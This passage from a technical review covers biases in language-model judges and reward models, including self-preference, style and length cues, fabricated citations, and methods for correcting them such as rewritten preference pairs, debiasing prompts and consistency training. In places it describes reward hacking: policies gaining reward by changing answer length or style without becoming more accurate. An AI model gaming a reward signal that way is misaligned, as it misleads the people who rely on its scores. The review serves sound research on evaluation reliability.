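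The objection is strong for emotional tone. One of the angry rewrites in the CALM data answers a question about the price of two cars with "Do I have to spell it out for you?" Someone who asked for help with arithmetic has good reason to prefer another answer. The pairs strengthen the objection because both answers reach the correct result, and the better one is better only because it is clearer and more coherent. A rewrite that makes it theatrical can remove that advantage.

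The pattern of changed verdicts supports the same conclusion but doesn't prove it. In the emotional-tone test, the prompt explains about 90% of the variation in which verdicts change among the text-writing judges. Some rewrites change almost every judge's verdict, while others change almost none. Lukassen and colleagues suggest that either these items are hard for any model or their rewrites changed more than the tone. Telling which is right would require human judgments of the same pairs.

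The citation test differs in that it leaves an answer's wording alone and adds a citation in brackets after it. The citations are invented, and one attributes a remark about a bird leaving its nest to Nelson Mandela. A false quotation is an error, so a judge that detects it should rate the answer lower, but how much lower is a separate question. Median accuracy among the 2026 judges fell from 67% to 31% when the better answer had a citation, so a single citation was usually enough to make them prefer the worse answer. Some of the "worse" answers in this set may be as good as the "better" ones, which would make the judges' preferences easy to reverse. These tests don't show whether the judges also penalize real sources. If they do, models trained on their labels would learn not to cite anything.

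Checking the rewrites with another model helps less than it seems to. The filter that Zhou and colleagues used kept 291 of 500 pairs for length, 397 for emotional tone, and only 297 for race. The race rewrites only added a short sentence at the start of an answer, which can't have spoiled the content of 203 answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro's judgments must have differed from many of the human labels before the rewrite, or the cue must have changed them. If the cue changed them, the filter removed some of the cases that sway a strong judge, and the benchmark understates the bias.

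Bharadwaj and colleagues tested reward models using two rewrites of each answer and human votes on every pair, a design that meets the objection much better. No study has yet used this design to test the 2026 judges on tone and citations.

### Favouring one's own answers

Self-preference needs a different kind of test, because adding a sentence to a prompt can't change which model wrote an answer. Koo and colleagues found that GPT-4 preferred its own answers in 78% of comparisons, but GPT-4 was also the strongest model in the group. Ye and colleagues compared the scores judges gave their own answers with the scores other models gave those answers. Qwen2 gave itself 7.64 out of 10 and received 6.58 from the others, while ChatGPT gave itself 5.21 and received 5.72. Their measure ignores the direction of the difference, so ChatGPT's lower score for itself also counts as self-enhancement.

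Questions with known answers can be used to check whether a judge's preference for its own answers is justified. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) reports that stronger models favour their own answers more, and that much of this preference is justified because their answers are more often correct. Harmful self-preference remains mainly on questions that the judge itself got wrong.

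Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, showed that even this harmful part has another explanation. A judge that couldn't solve a problem will probably also struggle to compare two solutions to it, and may pick its own wrong answer by accident. Their control replaces the judge's answer with an equally wrong or inferior one from a different model. Self-preference is then the difference

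P(judge picks its own inferior answer) − P(judge picks another model's inferior answer).

On AlpacaEval questions, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters chose its own inferior answer with a probability of 37.6%. The probability was only 4.9 percentage points lower for other models' inferior answers. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies using this comparison as a control, about half of the reported cases of self-preference lost statistical significance.

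After correction, self-preference in the Qwen2.5 family on AlpacaEval rose with model size, from about zero for the smallest model to 11.9 points for the one with 32 billion parameters. The uncorrected figure fell from 49.8% to 22.3% between the same two models, which made the larger models look fairer, because the small models' high figures mostly reflected confusion rather than a preference for their own answers.

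Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, controlled for answer quality in another way. Twenty models answered 100 questions, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer. Two answers counted as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points on a ten-point scale. Human experts agreed with this sorting in 79.8% of deliberately difficult cases. Each model then compared its own answers with equally good ones from other models, seeing each pair in both orders. Its bias is the share of these pairs in which it chose its own answer both times, minus the share of pairs of other models' answers in which it chose a given answer both times.

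LongCat-Flash-Chat, a large Chinese model, had the highest self-preference bias of the twenty models, at 0.741 − 0.434 = 0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, at 0.193 − 0.422 = −0.229. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured those of others, and three had a bias close to zero. So language models do not generally prefer their own answers, and strong models appear at both ends of the scale. The bias fell by 31.5% on average when judges chose a winner separately on each of five criteria, including accuracy and depth, and the majority decided the result.

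Subtracting the baseline does not seem to remove a judge's general taste in style, although Yang and colleagues argue that it does. When neither answer is the judge's own, either one can be the given answer, so the baseline is on average half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent. A judge that likes lists and writes many of them would still appear to favour its own answers. Whether the cause is self-preference or taste in style matters little for training data, since the labels are the same either way. If LongCat-Flash-Chat labelled pairs like these, its own answers would win at least 74% of the time, and a reward model trained on the labels would learn to give them an undeserved lead of at least one point.

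Results for newer models are less mixed. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked one another's answers to medical questions. All eight favoured their own answers, including the models whose answers ranked among the weakest. On average, they placed their own answers 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. Knowing who had written an answer didn't explain this preference. Because the comparison is with the other judges' rankings, the figure again includes any preference a judge has for the style it writes in.

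### Favouring relatives

A judge that favours its own style may also favour that style in other models. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which studies judges that assess text about images, reports signs of this among models based on Qwen. In nine of the twelve pairings of a judge with a different model from that family, the judge showed a preference for the other model. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) isolates the effect by never having a judge score its own answers, and cites earlier work in which judges favoured models that behave like them, whether or not the models were related.

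Developers often train a new model on answers written by an existing model, and the new model picks up some of the older one's style. If the older model or a relative of it then serves as the judge, it may score the new model too highly, a problem researchers call preference leakage. The two models can come from different companies and have different architectures, so a rule against judging one's own family wouldn't prevent it.

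To test for leakage, a researcher can train two copies of one model, each on answers from a different generator, and then have both generators compare the copies. Suppose the copies are equally good, but each generator's bias adds 0.3 to its log-odds of preferring the copy trained on its answers. Each generator will then prefer that copy 57% of the time, so the two will disagree about which copy is better. With only one judge, the 57% would look like a real difference in quality.

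A panel of judges from different model families can reduce both self-preference and leakage, because each judge favours different answers. It helps much less with the cues tested by Lukassen and colleagues. When an emotional rewrite changed one 2026 judge's verdict, it also changed a second judge's verdict 81% of the time, compared with 10% when the first judge's verdict stayed the same. A majority vote among such judges would mostly reproduce the reaction they share.

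## Rewriting preference pairs to remove misleading cues, from 2024

Besides correcting scores, researchers have tried changing the training pairs so that a cue no longer predicts which answer wins. Suppose answers with jargon win more often in a dataset because experts wrote many of the good ones. A reward model trained on these pairs could learn to reward either the expertise or the jargon. Researchers can separate the two by adding pairs in which the losing answer has jargon but no expertise. This is called counterfactual data augmentation because the new pairs show what the label would be if one feature were different.

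Deleting pairs is simpler than rewriting them but wastes data. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the WebGPT pairs by length, the reward model did little better than guessing. Balancing worked better on Stack Exchange, perhaps because those answers had other features that were easy to learn. The policy trained on that dataset wrote shorter answers than the starting model, and its answers did better in comparisons.

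### Wrong answers that look good

Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) observed in *OffsetBias* that a judge could often reject a bad answer when both answers had a similar style, but chose it when it looked more impressive. They built 8,504 pairs in which the worse answer contains a serious error but has qualities that judges tend to like. They first asked GPT-4 for wrong answers with a particular bias, but it rarely produced ones that were difficult enough. Asking for a particular kind of error worked better, and GPT-4's usual style made the answers attractive.

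For 3,062 of the pairs, GPT-4 changed an instruction into a similar one with a different request, then answered the new instruction. The better answer in each pair addressed the original instruction and came from a weaker model or an existing dataset. GPT-4's answer was the worse one, though it was usually more concrete.

For the other 5,442 pairs, GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus wrote a convincing answer with a specified flaw, such as a false fact or a missing part. One prompt's example describes the kookaburra, an Australian bird, as native to Korea. GPT-4 then checked that each answer was wrong. The researchers also discarded pairs that two existing judges both got right. Together, the two filters removed about 60% of the generated pairs.

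A small Llama judge trained on 268,000 ordinary pairs was right in 66.3% of trials on 80 test cases with misleading cues. Adding the new pairs to its training data raised this to 85.0%. The reward model FsfairX also improved from 7 to 14 correct out of 17 cases on length, but fell from 11 to 7 out of 12 on cases where the wrong answer repeats familiar knowledge instead of following the instruction.

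GPT-4 wrote most of the worse answers, while various models wrote the better ones. A reward model can therefore reduce its loss by giving GPT-4's style lower scores, without getting better at detecting errors. Park and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of the improvement. They recommend using the dataset only alongside ordinary pairs, because it "naturally introduces a bias in the opposite direction". GPT-4 wrote the preferred answers in most of the usual training data, so the two biases partly cancel when the data is combined.

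### Answers borrowed from other prompts

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM* (robust reward model), distinguish two possible causes of a label: how well an answer meets the needs of the prompt, and features that don't depend on the prompt, such as length or bold text. In ordinary data both answers are on topic, so a reward model can predict many labels without using the prompt. If the longer answer wins in 80% of pairs, always choosing the longer one gives 80% accuracy. Liu and colleagues therefore kept the existing answers and changed the prompts paired with them, rather than writing new answers.

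For each prompt, they take its two answers and the two answers to each of two other prompts picked at random. These six answers form 15 pairs. The last column of the table shows how the procedure affects a dataset in which 60% of chosen answers and 40% of rejected ones contain a list. The column covers only pairs where exactly one answer has a list, and a tie counts as half a win.

| Answers in the pair | Pairs | Label | Wins for the answer with a list |
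|---|---|---|---|
| Both written for this prompt | 1 | unchanged | 69% |
| One written for this prompt, one for another | 8 | the answer written for this prompt wins | 50% |
| Both written for other prompts | 6 | tie | 50% |
| All pairs | 15 | | 51% |

The list now barely predicts the label, although nobody had to identify lists as a problem. In practice, Liu and colleagues kept only new pairs on which an ordinary reward model's prediction was off by at least 0.2. With 700,000 original pairs, they had 2.4 million pairs in total.

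They argue that training on these pairs removes the influence of features unrelated to the prompt. That conclusion is too strong, because only the original pairs compare two on-topic answers. A reward model could learn to check the topic first and still score lists higher whenever both answers are on topic.

Their experiments suggest that the robust reward model learned something more general. They added "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the chosen answers in the training data, then inserted the same phrase at random into new answers. The ordinary reward model picked answers with the phrase more often than the robust one did, even though all the answers were on topic.

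They also used the reward models to train policies. Gemma 2 9B wrote five answers to each prompt, a reward model picked the best and worst, and they trained Gemma on these pairs with DPO. Replacing the ordinary reward model with the robust one shortened the policy's answers from an average of 2,416 characters to 1,723 and raised its length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate from 33.5% to 52.5%. The ordinary win rate also rose, from 41.1% to 43.3%, although its judge favours longer answers. A policy trained with *ODIN*, which separates length from quality inside the reward model, wrote even shorter answers (1,559 characters) but had an ordinary win rate of only 37.1%. Leaving out the tie pairs lowered the length-controlled win rate by less than a percentage point.

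The method can also remove useful information. It labels two off-topic answers a tie even if only one contains broken code, which is a fault under any prompt. This might help explain why accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning pairs fell from 94.6% to 90.6%, while the overall average rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. Liu and colleagues suggest instead that misleading features affect mathematics and code less, which would explain why accuracy did not rise, but not why it fell.

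### Changing quality instead of style

Many features can mislead a reward model, and most of them are unknown, but the qualities that make an answer good are fewer and easier to name. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, use this difference in a method called Crome. A language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy, then rewrites answers to improve or damage one quality at a time. Each rewrite is paired with its original, and the better of the two is labeled as preferred.

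These pairs can introduce new misleading cues. Making an answer clearer may also make it longer, so length would again predict the label. Crome therefore also puts pairs of answers, both original and rewritten, under an unrelated question and labels each pair a tie. The gain in clarity no longer matters there, but the difference in length remains, and the reward model learns to give it no value. If Δ is the difference between the two rewards, the loss for a tie is

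−½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)].

It is lowest, at 0.69, when the rewards are equal, and rises to 0.81 when they differ by one point.

Srivastava and colleagues also tested a more obvious way to vary only the style, which is to paraphrase an answer and label the two versions a tie. But a paraphrase can change the content by accident, and it doesn't cover the variety of styles found in real answers. Putting existing answers under an unrelated question avoids both problems.

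With Gemma 2 9B as the reward model, average accuracy on RewardBench was 79.1% after ordinary training, 83.5% with *RRM* and 85.5% with Crome. Most of Crome's advantage over *RRM* came from the safety pairs. On the hardest chat pairs, where the longer answer is usually wrong, Crome scored 65.8% against *RRM*'s 69.2%. The average is therefore weak evidence that Crome removes length bias better. A test that alters answers without changing their meaning, for example by adding irrelevant text, gives better evidence. In such a test, a version of Crome that compares two answers directly beat its *RRM* counterpart on 21 of 23 kinds of alteration.

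Srivastava and colleagues had Crome and the ordinary reward model each pick the best of 32 answers, without training a policy. GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice in 44.8% of cases and the ordinary model's in 21.9%, and the rest were ties.

### One pair from start to finish

Bharadwaj and colleagues used rewriting to reduce the five biases they had measured: length, structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For jargon, suppose the question is "What are the health benefits of regular exercise?" The chosen answer is "Regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles, and reduces stress," and the rejected answer is "Exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight." A language model labels both answers as free of jargon, so the pair is suitable for rewriting.

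GPT-4o then rewrites only the rejected answer. The new version begins "Physical activity facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis" and describes weight control in similar terms.

A cautious developer would next check that the rewrite didn't improve the rejected answer, because a rewrite that added a missing benefit could make the old label wrong. Here, the rewritten answer still covers only blood pressure and weight, and it is harder to read, so the chosen answer should still be preferred. Bharadwaj and colleagues' procedure has no separate check for this and relies on the rejected answer having been worse already.

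The new pair labels the original chosen answer as better than the jargon version. Suppose the reward model gives the chosen answer 1.2 points, the plain rejected answer 0.7 and the jargon version 1.5. The loss is 0.47 on the original pair and 0.85 on the new one. Training on the new pair raises the chosen answer's reward and lowers the jargon version's. Over many such pairs with different content, the most consistent way to reduce the loss is to reduce the bonus for jargon.

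Bharadwaj and colleagues made 500 to 1,000 such pairs for each bias and trained the four reward models further on them, adding some ordinary pairs for the jargon and structure biases. Average miscalibration (the share of choices that differ from the human majority's) fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between how often the reward models and people preferred the exaggerated version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. RewardBench scores stayed about the same.

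The results differed widely between biases. Miscalibration fell by 22.7 points for vagueness and 17.0 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose by 4.7 for structure and 3.8 for sycophancy. Only the changes for vagueness and jargon were larger than chance could easily explain.

A reward model might also learn to recognize GPT-4o's rewriting, since only the rejected answers were rewritten. This can't fully explain the improvement, because GPT-4o rewrote both answers in the test pairs. But because the exaggerated test answers came from GPT-4o, the results don't show how well the correction works on jargon from other writers.

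The original reward models had already trained on a collection that included OffsetBias, a dataset built to counter biases in general. Park and colleagues had identified a preference for complex terminology as a bias, but these reward models still chose jargon more than twice as often as people did, so the dataset evidently did not remove this bias.

### Finding the biases first

To find biases without choosing them in advance, He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, trained a language model to read two answers and describe what might have made a reward model score one higher. To test a description, another model added the described behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removed it from the higher-scoring one. The description passed if the first edit raised the reward and the second lowered it. They used DPO to train the explainer to prefer descriptions that passed. For the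 reward model FsfairX, 48% of the best explainer's descriptions passed, compared with 36% of GPT-4o's.

For each reward model, He and colleagues then examined 50 pairs. They kept descriptions that passed the test and came from pairs where the reward model disagreed with the human label. For the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, this produced six suspected biases, including padding, polished language, repeating the user's context and adding precise statements of uncertainty.

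For each bias, the researchers sampled 500 pairs from the Skywork collection and had GPT-4o add the behaviour to the rejected answer. They kept a pair only if a second GPT-4o call, shown the answers in random order, judged the chosen answer still better and found the behaviour only in the rewritten one. This check and a length limit left 775 of about 3,000 candidates for RM-Mistral-7B, or about 130 per bias. The sets for the other two reward models contained 811 and 528 pairs.

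The researchers mixed these with an equal number of ordinary pairs. For comparison, they also trained each reward model on only ordinary pairs, keeping the total number the same. The table gives percent accuracy on RewardHackBench, a test of reward hacking, and on JudgeBiasBench.

| Reward model | Benchmark | Original | Ordinary pairs only | With targeted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
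| FsfairX | JudgeBiasBench | 62.6 | 65.1 | 70.4 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | JudgeBiasBench | 69.0 | 70.1 | 74.5 |
| Skywork-V2 1.7B | RewardHackBench | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |
| Skywork-V2 1.7B | JudgeBiasBench | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.6 |

More than half of the improvement on RewardHackBench came from ordinary pairs. The targeted pairs mattered more on JudgeBiasBench, except for the newest reward model, which had less bias to remove. Bharadwaj and colleagues compared their results only with the original reward models, so some of their improvement could also have come from further training. Neither study used its repaired reward models to train a policy.

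Even when a possible bias is found automatically, someone still has to decide whether it is a bias. In one of He and colleagues' examples, a user says that a model's accuracy should be around 70% and varies by about two points between runs. The rewrite adds "roughly 80–90% confidence", a figure with no basis in the question. It is reasonable to penalize the invented figure, but a reward model might also learn to penalize an answer that correctly mentions the two-point variation.

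Using GPT-4o for both the rewriting and the check creates another problem. If a cue sways GPT-4o, it may judge the rewritten answer better and discard the pair. The training data would then lose examples of the cues that most affect a strong judge. If GPT-4o instead fails to detect a real improvement in the rewritten answer, the reward model learns to penalize that improvement.

### When the correction goes too far

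Labelling the answer with the cue worse every time creates an incentive to penalize the cue. Let q be the better answer's deserved lead and b the reward model's bonus for the cue. When the worse answer has the cue, the loss is

−log σ(q − b).

With q = 1, the loss is 0.51 at b = 0.6 and 0.31 at b = 0, but it falls further, to 0.13, at b = −1. Nothing in these pairs tells the reward model to stop at zero. If the better answer has the cue equally often, the average loss is

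−½[log σ(q − b) + log σ(q + b)],

which is lowest at b = 0. Ties between an answer and an equally good rewrite have the same effect.

Bharadwaj and colleagues' results on structure and sycophancy fit this explanation. The reward models had not favoured lists or flattery more than people did, but training on the new pairs lowered both preferences, which moved the models further from human judgments. Measuring people's preferences first would have shown that neither needed lowering. JudgeBiasBench can't detect this kind of overcorrection.

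RM-Bench includes pairs in which the correct answer has the more elaborate style (Easy) and pairs in which it has the plainer one (Hard). In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) used RM-Bench to reweight existing preference pairs rather than rewrite them. They sampled many slightly different versions of a trained reward model. For each training pair, they checked whether versions that fitted it better also did better or worse on RM-Bench's Easy, Normal and Hard pairs. From this they calculated weights that should improve results on the Hard pairs and worsen them on the Easy ones, then retrained the reward model.

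Accuracy rose by 14.2 points on the Hard pairs and fell by 14.0 on the Easy ones, where style favours the right answer. The reward model still favoured elaborate answers, but less strongly, as the gap between Easy and Hard narrowed from 45 points to 17. Overall accuracy didn't improve, and accuracy on RewardBench 2, which wasn't used to choose the weights, fell by 1.4 points.

*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) corrects the score instead of the data, but it shows how overcorrection can appear in a policy's answers. The policy was trained on mathematics problems with a score that favoured short answers. Its answers became 35.2% shorter during training without a correction and 33.6% longer with the full correction. The corrected score still favoured shorter answers among the correct ones and longer answers among the incorrect ones, so the policy could gain reward by changing length without becoming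 more accurate.

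## Warnings, reasoning and training for biased judges, from 2025

Rewritten pairs help only those who can train the model. Many developers label their data with a closed model such as GPT or Claude, where they can change little besides the prompt.

### Warnings and criteria

The easiest remedy is to warn the judge about the bias, but this seldom helps much. Yang, Bao and colleagues, in *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge* (2025), gave Llama 3.1 70B a prompt that named the biases to avoid. Accuracy rose from 56.2% to 57.6% when the wrong answer was much longer, and from 65.6% to 66.4% when the prompt claimed that most people preferred the wrong answer. With emotional rewrites, accuracy fell slightly.

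The effect also depends on the bias. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested debiasing prompts on three models. The prompts made answers to opinion questions much less dependent on the order of the options, a gain of 40.5 points on their measure. They barely changed order effects in comparisons of two answers, the case that matters for preference labels. Accuracy fell by 4.4 points on a set of decision problems that includes anchoring and sunk costs.

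Another common idea is to make the judge consider each criterion before deciding. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, compared three prompts on five small open judges. With the plain prompt, the judge had to say which of two summaries was better. With the criteria prompt, it had to evaluate accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. With the third prompt, it had to write notes on each criterion with supporting quotations, then score the summaries from those notes alone.

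The researchers then padded one summary with redundant text. The share of verdicts favouring it rose by 4 to 11 percentage points under the plain prompt, 9 to 14 under the criteria prompt and at most 2 under the fixed notes. A more confident tone had similar effects. Naming criteria therefore made these judges more biased, perhaps because padding can be mistaken for completeness and a confident tone for fluency.

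The results for fixed notes have no confidence intervals. Most of the test pairs were also paraphrases with the same content, so a tie was the right verdict. Judges with fixed notes called 82% to 94% of such pairs a tie, while the plain prompt produced almost no ties. The test doesn't show whether judges with fixed notes would still notice a small real difference.

A judge's verdict can also depend on whether it handles the criteria together or one at a time. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026), Gemma-4-31B's verdicts on a full set of rules were inconsistent with its verdicts on the separate rules 70.9% of the time. Training the model to agree with its own separate verdicts lowered this to 37.5%. This made it more consistent but may not have made it more accurate, since those verdicts could themselves be wrong.

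### Nine strategies compared

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*) compared nine strategies on five judges in experiments run between April and June 2025. The strategies included a plain prompt, a rubric with five criteria, step-by-step analysis, and swapping the order of the answers and calling any disagreement a tie. A combined strategy used the last three. Others took majority votes, and one supplied reference answers.

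The tests used 400 MT-Bench comparisons with human labels, 200 LLMBar pairs in which the worse answer has superficially attractive features, and 375 constructed pairs that each isolate one bias. On the constructed pairs, the bias score is the share of verdicts for the answer with the feature being tested minus the share for the other answer. The table gives these scores and the percentage of MT-Bench verdicts that matched the human label.

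| Judge | Style bias, plain prompt | Length bias, plain prompt | Length bias, combined | Agreement, plain prompt | Agreement, step by step | Agreement, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 66.0 | 66.2 | 65.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 63.5 | 65.5 | 71.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | −0.12 | 0.14 | 58.0 | 65.2 | 69.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 65.0 | 66.0 | 69.5 |
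| GPT-4o | 0.10 | −0.04 | 0.28 | 65.0 | 65.4 | 65.7 |

Style bias here means preferring an answer with headings, lists and bold text to the same content in plain prose. It ranged from 0.10 to 0.76, while position bias was never above 0.04. The position test understates position bias because it showed the judges two identical answers, which are easy to call a tie. Order still changed a fair number of verdicts on real MT-Bench pairs, where swapping the answers raised GPT-4o's share of ties from 4% to 21% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 3% to 14%.

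Soumik and a volunteer compared 30 of the pairs and preferred the formatted version 57% of the time. GPT-4o preferred it 53% of the time, and the other judges 73% to 97%. Two annotators are very few, but the gap between them and the judges other than GPT-4o is large. The preference for formatting was strongest on technical questions and weakest on creative writing, so part of it may reflect readability.

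With 20 comparisons between a strategy and the plain prompt, about one would look significant by chance. Soumik therefore applied the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. In a regression that accounts for some pairs being harder than others, three gains remained significant: the combined strategy for Claude (11.5 points) and Gemini Flash (7.5), and step-by-step analysis for Claude (7.3). In a simpler paired test, only the two gains from the combined strategy remained significant. Gemini Pro and GPT-4o had no significant gain from any strategy.

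The combined strategy improved agreement but left style bias at 0.73 for Claude and 0.74 for Gemini Pro, and it shifted four of the five judges' preferences towards longer answers. Step-by-step analysis alone lowered style bias to 0.49 for Claude and 0.60 for Gemini Pro.

Some of the gain in agreement is also useless for training, because it comes from ties, which DPO can't use. Swapping adds only ties, so it can raise agreement only on the 24% of MT-Bench pairs that people had called ties. For Gemini Flash, swapping alone raised agreement by 4.7 points, over half the combined strategy's gain. On LLMBar, where one answer is always better, swapping lowered agreement for all five judges, by 1.5 to 11.1 points, though a developer building training data would drop the tied pairs.

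Step-by-step analysis has worked better for choosing the winning response. It did not lower any judge's agreement on either benchmark, and it raised Claude's agreement on LLMBar from 74% to 87%.

### A second model that checks the verdict

Yang and colleagues proposed the Reasoning-based Bias Detector, a separate model that checks a judge's verdict for bias. Its input is the question, the answers, the verdict, the judge's name and a description of four biases: length, position, claims of majority support and emotional tone. It writes an analysis that ends with a yes or no on whether the verdict is biased. The verdict stands if the detector finds no bias. Otherwise, the judge receives the analysis and decides again, repeating this until the detector finds no bias or the process reaches a set limit.

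To train it, the researchers built 500 examples for each bias, with and without the cue. For length bias, they used school mathematics problems and cut the correct answer down to its final number, but left the full working in the wrong answer. A verdict counted as biased if the judge was right without the cue and wrong with it. A teacher model then explained why each verdict was or wasn't biased. The researchers kept 1,670 explanations that reached the known conclusion and used them to fine-tune four reasoning models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

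Tests of the detector used eight judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The version with 8 billion parameters raised accuracy by 37.2 points for length bias, 9.9 for claimed majorities and 8.5 for tone, an average of 18.5. For position bias, it raised the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders by 7.2 points.

The length result may have little to do with bias. A detector that compares a bare number with a worked solution can solve the problem itself and pass the answer to the judge. GPT-4o's accuracy on these pairs was 71.6% alone, 76.4% when told only whether the detector had found a bias, and 91.2% when shown the full analysis. One would expect this pattern if the analysis mostly corrected judgment errors. A useful comparison would be a reasoning model of the same size that gave its own verdict without mentioning bias.

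The detector trained on explanations still performed well on a new set where the longer answer was always right, so it had at least not learned to flag every long answer. A version trained only on yes-or-no labels got everything in that set wrong.

Gains were smaller on other benchmarks. Yang and colleagues tested biases from length and claimed majorities on LLMBar and on JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs in areas such as mathematics and coding. The 8-billion-parameter detector raised average accuracy by 1 to 2 points, and the largest one by 5 to 11. Strong judges such as GPT-4o were more likely to keep a verdict the detector had flagged as biased. Among the judges that kept such verdicts, smaller closed models were wrong most often.

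### Judges that reason at length

If an analysis written by another model helps a judge, a judge that writes its own might not need the other model. The cleanest test compares the judge's decisions with and without reasoning first. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), when researchers added cues meant to bias the judge, it was 5 to 12 points more consistent with reasoning than without on difficult chat questions, depending on the bias.

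Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, found that models like DeepSeek-R1 were still biased by claims of majority support, appeals to authority, the position of answers and distracting information. They were more robust than ordinary models specifically on factual questions. They tended to favour later answers, and phrases that imitate reflection influenced their verdicts.

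In the benchmark by Zhou and colleagues, however, a cue made three reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, change only 10% to 12% of their correct verdicts to wrong ones. Kimi K2, which the researchers don't count as a reasoning model, lost 12.4%, so general ability rather than reasoning may explain much of the result.

The reasoning models outperformed Kimi K2 most clearly on position bias. When the test moved the better answer from first place to second, 7.9% of DeepSeek-R1's correct verdicts became wrong, compared with 25.4% of Kimi K2's. This move helps a judge that favours later answers, so the test can't detect that bias, which Wang and colleagues reported.

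Reasoning probably helps most when the judge can check something, such as a calculation or a fact. When two answers differ only in formatting, the judge has nothing to check, and Claude's style bias is still substantial, at 0.49, after step-by-step analysis.

### Rewarding the same verdict in both orders

Developers with access to a judge's weights can train it to reason better. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, did this at Meta with 22,000 pairs of answers, built so that the better answer in each pair was known. In 5,000 pairs, which answered mathematics problems, the worse answer had the wrong result. In the other 17,000, which answered ordinary requests, a model produced the worse answer by responding to an altered version of the request.

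The training method is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The judge writes several analyses and verdicts for the same pair of responses. Each gets a reward, and training makes those with above-average rewards for the group more likely. The basic reward is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise. A stricter version gives 1 only if the verdict is correct with the responses in either order.

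Suppose a judge always picks the first answer. It is right in one order and wrong in the other, so its basic reward averages 0.5, the same as for guessing. Under the stricter rule its reward is always 0, which is worse than the 0.25 average for guessing. A judge that is right 70% of the time in each order averages about 0.49.

The table shows the results for judges with 8 billion parameters on answers to questions with known solutions. All figures are percentages.

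| Judge | Right in one order, on average | Right in both orders | Verdict changes with order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before training | 54.4 | 30.2 | 44.1 |
| Basic reward, one order per pair | 58.0 | 38.3 | 36.7 |
| Basic reward, both orders | 58.8 | 39.1 | 36.8 |
| Reward only if right in both | 58.3 | 43.9 | 28.7 |

The stricter reward made the judge more consistent but not more accurate. Verdicts agreed across the two orders on 71% of pairs, compared with 63% without the stricter reward, and about 62% of the agreed verdicts were right in both cases. A developer who drops inconsistent pairs would keep more labels, with about the same accuracy.

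Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a judge to score each answer alone, so the order of the answers cannot affect the scores. They rewarded it when it gave the better answer the higher score. This judge was right on 53.8% of pairs and gave equal scores on 9.4%, so its advantage over judges that compare answers is that it seldom fails to choose. Counting ties as half right gives 58.5%, almost exactly the accuracy of those judges.

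Training did improve judgment more broadly. With the basic reward, accuracy rose from 69.5% to 85.7% on RewardBench and from 54.0% to 73.4% on RM-Bench.

Later methods build on the same idea. *J4R* (2025) treats the two orders of the answers as equivalent starting points within GRPO, and *MJ1* (2026) extends the consistency reward to judges of text and images. Such methods are most needed for small open judges, since the general 2026 models that Lukassen and colleagues tested had little position bias left.

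Rewarding a judge for its verdict doesn't separate good reasons from bad ones. A judge that rejects the answer that 0.11 is larger than 0.9 earns the same reward whether it does so because the arithmetic is wrong or because the answer is longer. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) describes this as a weakness of the dominant way to train judges, which gives every word of the analysis equal credit and doesn't use any written explanations in the training data.

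### Training on answers with cues

Zhou and colleagues addressed more biases by adding the cues that trigger them to the training data. For each pair in an existing preference dataset, GPT-4o wrote additional, worse answers that contained subtle errors and a conspicuous cue, such as an authoritative citation. GPT-4o then checked that the original chosen answer was still better. For biases involving position, claimed majorities and imitated reflection, the researchers instead changed the order of the answers or the prompt.

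Judges that write text first imitated a small set of analyses by GPT-4o, 100 per bias, then trained with GRPO on correct verdicts. Reward models used a contrastive loss, which compares the chosen answer with several worse ones at once:

−log [exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + exp(s⁻/τ) + Σ exp(s̃ᵢ/τ))].

Here s⁺ is the chosen answer's score, s⁻ is the plain rejected answer's score, and s̃ᵢ are the scores of the worse answers with cues. τ sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences between scores. With no cue answers and τ = 1, the loss is the Bradley–Terry loss. Suppose the chosen answer scores 1.2, the plain rejected one 0.7 and one with a cue 1.5. At τ = 1, the update pushes down the score of the answer with the cue more than twice as hard as that of the plain one (0.46 against 0.21), because its score is higher.

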